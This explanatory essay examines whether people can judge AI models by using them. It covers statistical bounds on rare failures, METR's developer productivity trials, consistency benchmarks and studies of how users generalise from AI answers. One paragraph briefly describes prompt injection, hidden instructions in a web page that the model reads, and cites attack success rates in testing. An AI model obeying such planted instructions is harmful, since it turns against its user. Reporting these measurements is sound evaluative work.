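Direct use can still help people interpret such results. Users could try both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 to get a feel for what the difference between their scores meant in practice. Most benchmarks put Opus 4.8 about midway between Opus 4.7 and Mythos, so users could then estimate Mythos's capabilities by imagining a second improvement of about the same size. That estimate would have been too low for hacking, where Mythos was unusually far ahead.

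### Failures too rare to notice

With a public model, the difficulty is that a person's own trials may be too few to include the failures that matter. Suppose that a model fails at a task with probability *p*, independently each time. The chance that it succeeds *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* successes and no failures. If the true rate were higher, a perfect run would happen less than 5% of the time.

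After 10 successes the bound is about 26%, so ten good answers in a row could come from a model that fails one time in four. After 30 successes it is 9.5%, and after 300 it is 1%. Even 1% can be too high for a long job. An agent with an independent 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step would complete 50 steps only about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰).

Some dangerous failures are rarer still. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page, hoping the model will follow them. In Anthropic's tests, these attacks succeeded 0.26% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.07% of the time against Opus 4.7, a difference Mowshowitz considered large. At the 0.26% rate, a user would have to make about 1,150 independent attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing one succeed.

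The calculation also assumes that the past trials resemble the future tasks. People can easily break this assumption by trying a model on simple requests and then trusting it with hard ones, or by asking a single question 30 times. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs (2025)* compared models' answers to benchmark questions and to paraphrases of them. On average, the models answered about 70–85% of the questions consistently, and their answers to the rest changed with the wording. So 30 successes with one wording may not be good evidence that the model will succeed with the next user's wording.

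Trials can also go out of date. Thorough tests of Claude Code in February 2026 would have been a poor guide to how it behaved in late March. And the bound is too low if the user counted some bad answers as successes.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between succeeding once and succeeding consistently. Its 544 questions are easy for most people. One asks how many of the front mugs in a picture of coffee mugs have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original question and three close variations. The top five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variations. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score, 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's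 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

Some of this fall comes from multiplying probabilities, since a model with an independent 97% chance of getting each of four questions right would get all four right about 89% of the time. The models seldom lacked the ability altogether. Kelly and colleagues compared 12 models and found that the score for succeeding at least once ranged only from 98.5% to 100%, while the score for consistent success ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. A person who asks again after every wrong answer, and remembers the answer that worked, would find these models almost equally good, but their performance would differ greatly in an automated job where nobody checked the answers.

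The scores overstate how often models fail at easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues started from widely shared social media posts about elementary mistakes, much like the videos Karpathy described. They wrote new questions, and kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. Someone who only types to a chatbot would run into few of these failures compared with someone who sends it photographs.

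## Experiments on what people learn from using AI

Even someone who has used AI for many hours can be wrong about how much it helps. METR found an example in early 2025, when it compared programmers' impressions of AI with their working times. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years.

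Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw with even odds then decided whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. They mostly used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden, and reported how long each took.

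Becker and colleagues defined the effect of AI as

*S* = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1,

and adjusted their estimate for the difficulty of the tasks. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Experts in economics and machine learning, who had only read about the study's design, were even further off. They predicted cuts of 39% and 38%.

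### Why the developers misjudged their speed

A developer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it. The developers were reasonably good at estimating time in general, as their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI, but they were wrong about the difference AI made.

Screen recordings showed that when AI was allowed, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They may have noticed the typing they avoided more than the time they spent checking. Some also said that the work took less effort with AI, which is easy to mistake for working faster.

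Recording task times would not have solved the problem for any one developer. Each completed about 15 tasks, roughly eight with AI and seven without. If the logarithm of the time per task has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the average log times with and without AI has a standard error of σ√(1/8 + 1/7), or about 0.52σ. Suppose that σ = ln 2, so that tasks commonly take half or twice the typical time. The comparison would then often be off by a factor of about 1.4, which is larger than the measured slowdown of 1.19. METR could detect the slowdown because it pooled many developers' tasks and adjusted for difficulty.

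The trial is good evidence against judging time savings by feel. It provides much less evidence about direct use when the user can see the result, such as when a programmer wants to know whether a model can fix a certain bug at all.

The slowdown may not apply to other kinds of programming. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, which the developers knew very well, and Becker and colleagues thought that AI could still greatly speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant wrote that they had kept important or daunting tasks out of the study for fear of having to do them without AI. They had also left out large open-ended projects, where AI might have helped more. Such omissions could make AI look less useful than it was, but they don't explain why the developers misjudged AI's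 effect on the tasks they did submit.

### METR's follow-up

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included slowdowns of up to 9%.

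METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit. Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, and another completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to accept the rules. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

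METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much. It relied partly on conversations with the developers, a kind of evidence that its first trial had given reason to doubt. Developers who turn down paid work because they can't use AI are more convincing than developers who praise AI, because they give up money. But people would also turn down that work if AI made the job more pleasant without making it faster.

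The 19% slowdown therefore applies to the tools of early 2025. Neither experiment covered later models such as Opus 4.8 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The reasons the developers misjudged their speed could still apply with better models, since a person still does each task only once.

People have meanwhile begun reporting larger gains from AI. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. The two measures can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the usual time, even though the project had little need for one.

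Seven respondents put the increase in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR weakly favored the explanation that these staff knew about the earlier trial and had corrected for it, though they could also have overcorrected.

### Guessing where a model will succeed next

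Users also have to decide whether to trust a model with tasks they haven't tried. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make this decision. They defined a "human generalization function", *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*), as a person's belief that model *f* will answer question *x* correctly after seeing how it answered question *x′*.

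They gave an example of how a more capable model can mislead its users more. One model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user sees that the first model is limited and gives it only arithmetic, so its answers are always right. The same user sees the second model solve a multivariable problem and trusts it with all mathematics. If the questions are split equally among arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus, the second model gets a third of them wrong, although it can answer everything the first model can.

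Vafa and colleagues measured how people generalize by asking them to estimate the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, then showing them its answer to another question and letting them revise the estimate. They collected 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 benchmark tasks. People did not revise their estimates for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so the survey concentrated on pairs that were likely to prompt a revision.

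Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to predict these changes of mind, and used its predictions to test eight models. They gave each pair of questions a score of

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*),

where *y* is 1 if the model is right about the new question and 0 if it is wrong, and *b* is the person's predicted belief that it will be right. A larger α puts more weight on the model's errors. It represents a more cautious user, who relies on the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α).

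GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models, 0.569, for a user who needs 50% confidence, but the worst, 0.379, for one who needs 99%. Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the best score at 99%, 0.392. Vafa and colleagues concluded that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

The second ranking is weaker evidence than it may appear. At 99%, nearly all the weight falls on questions the model got wrong, so the score is close to people's average doubt about those questions. They were about 38% doubtful where GPT-4 was wrong and 39% where Alpaca was wrong, a small difference to estimate from 500 sampled pairs. The score also barely reflects that GPT-4 made fewer mistakes. A more striking result is that people had too little doubt about every tested model's wrong answers.

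People made these errors when they extended a known result to a different question, so checking answers would not have prevented them. In one case, Llama-2 70B correctly tracked the positions of players in a soccer match, then failed on a nearly identical problem. The study is evidence against drawing broad conclusions from one answer, but not against testing a model repeatedly on the work it will do.

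The eight models are now old, but people also generalize too far in newer work. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people carried expectations from their most recent task over to the next, when they should have started afresh. Someone impressed by a model's fluent writing might therefore trust it too much on facts.

### Expecting AI to find hard what people find hard

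One explanation for such errors is that people judge an AI as they would a person. A teacher can reasonably doubt that a student who fails an easy sum will manage a hard one. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, tested whether people reason this way about ChatGPT. They used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, and defined a problem's difficulty as the share of people who got it wrong.

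ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, answered 82% of the problems correctly and did about equally well on the ones people found easy and the ones they found hard. But the 911 participants who predicted its performance expected it to get about 90% of the easiest problems right and only 65% of the hardest. Their expectations rose more when they saw it solve a hard problem than an easy one, and fell more when they saw it fail an easy problem than a hard one. Both reactions make sense for a human student, but how hard people found a problem barely predicted whether ChatGPT would solve it.

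In another experiment, 117 people made 60 choices between giving a problem to a human and giving it to an AI. After each choice they learned whether their pick had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard problems. When the AI had a name and seemed to type its answers, 55% of participants settled on that policy, and 34% chose the AI for everything. When it was a plain "black box," 73% settled on the best policy and 15% chose the AI for everything.

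Chance explains some of the mistakes. A participant who tried both options on 15 easy problems each would be trying to detect a gap of 12 percentage points with a standard error of about 16 points. But chance affected both groups, so it doesn't readily explain why people did worse with the humanlike version. The result is a problem for advocates of direct use because these participants did see outcomes. However, they saw only the outcomes of their own picks, so someone who always chose the AI would never learn that humans were better at the easy problems.

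*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found a similar tendency when people predicted GPT-4o's decisions. Their predictions were closer to what other people chose than to what the model chose.

A more recent experiment only partly supported Dreyfuss and Raux's findings. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. Participants saw one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a $0.50 reward if it succeeded.

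The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than errors on hard ones, but they lowered people's general expectations of AI more in a questionnaire. The results may differ from the earlier study's because the evidence was clearer. Dreyfuss and Raux showed people one result before asking them to revise a prediction, while Anthis and colleagues showed ten results in order of difficulty and then a summary.

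Participants learned the right lesson from the outcomes, though they may have learned too little. This supports judging a tool by using it when the user finds out which attempts failed. If the tool had kept making errors at the same rate, four more errors in ten would have cut the expected reward by 20 cents, but bids fell by only 6 cents. However, participants had to write their own prompts and may have expected those prompts to cause some failures.

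### Judging one's own work with AI

People who use AI on a task also have to judge how well they did with its help. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with help from GPT-4o. Participants had to send the model at least one message about each problem. They scored 13.0 on average, compared with 9.5 in an earlier study of people working without AI, but believed they had scored 16.5. Those who reported more technical knowledge of AI were slightly worse at estimating their score.

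Participants were almost as confident in their incorrect answers (an average of 77 on a scale from 0 to 100) as in their correct ones (82). More than half said they relied heavily on the model, often by pasting in the question and accepting the reply.

In a second experiment, Fernandes and colleagues offered a bonus for accurate self-assessment and included a group who worked without AI. People with AI scored 13.3 and guessed 17.1, while people without it scored 9.7 and guessed 13.6. AI improved scores, but both groups overestimated theirs by nearly four points, which casts doubt on AI as the cause of the earlier overestimate.

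In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), however, people on average predicted lower scores on a six-item test than they got. The gap was 0.93 items for people who had no AI and 0.53 for people who had an ordinary AI assistant, but the differences among the study's five groups were not statistically significant. These studies count against rating one's own work only when there is no answer key, since a person who checked the 20 logic answers would know their score.

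### Beliefs before and after use

Fernandes and colleagues also asked participants, before and after they used the model, what it would score on its own. The average estimate rose from 16.5 to 17.7, although GPT-4o actually averaged 13.65. These averages are rough, because the answers are so spread out that a few people must have entered impossible scores. But estimates from the 59 participants who scored exactly 14 were less scattered, and their average also rose from 16.5 to 17.7. Using the model for less than an hour, without finding out which answers were right, made people's beliefs about it less accurate.

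Using a model had a better effect in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026). Researchers oversold a language model to some participants and undersold it to others, then had everyone do three tasks with it. Both groups' impressions became more accurate, but the group that had been oversold the model still thought more highly of it. How well people did on the tasks did not predict how their impressions changed. The changes depended on whether the model had met their expectations and how their confidence in themselves had shifted. Three tasks are a short trial, though many people form an opinion of a new model after fewer.

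Working with AI can also raise some expectations of it while lowering others. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), researchers who worked with AI came to see it as more useful in practice, but expected it to help less with speed and ease. It is hard to tell whether such changes make people's beliefs more accurate without also measuring what the AI can do.

No published experiment appears to have assigned some people to use a model and others to read its benchmark scores, then tested which group better predicted its performance. METR's first trial did measure the same developers' beliefs before and after many hours of use. Their estimate of the time AI saved them fell from 24% to 20%, but the true figure was 43 percentage points below their first estimate.
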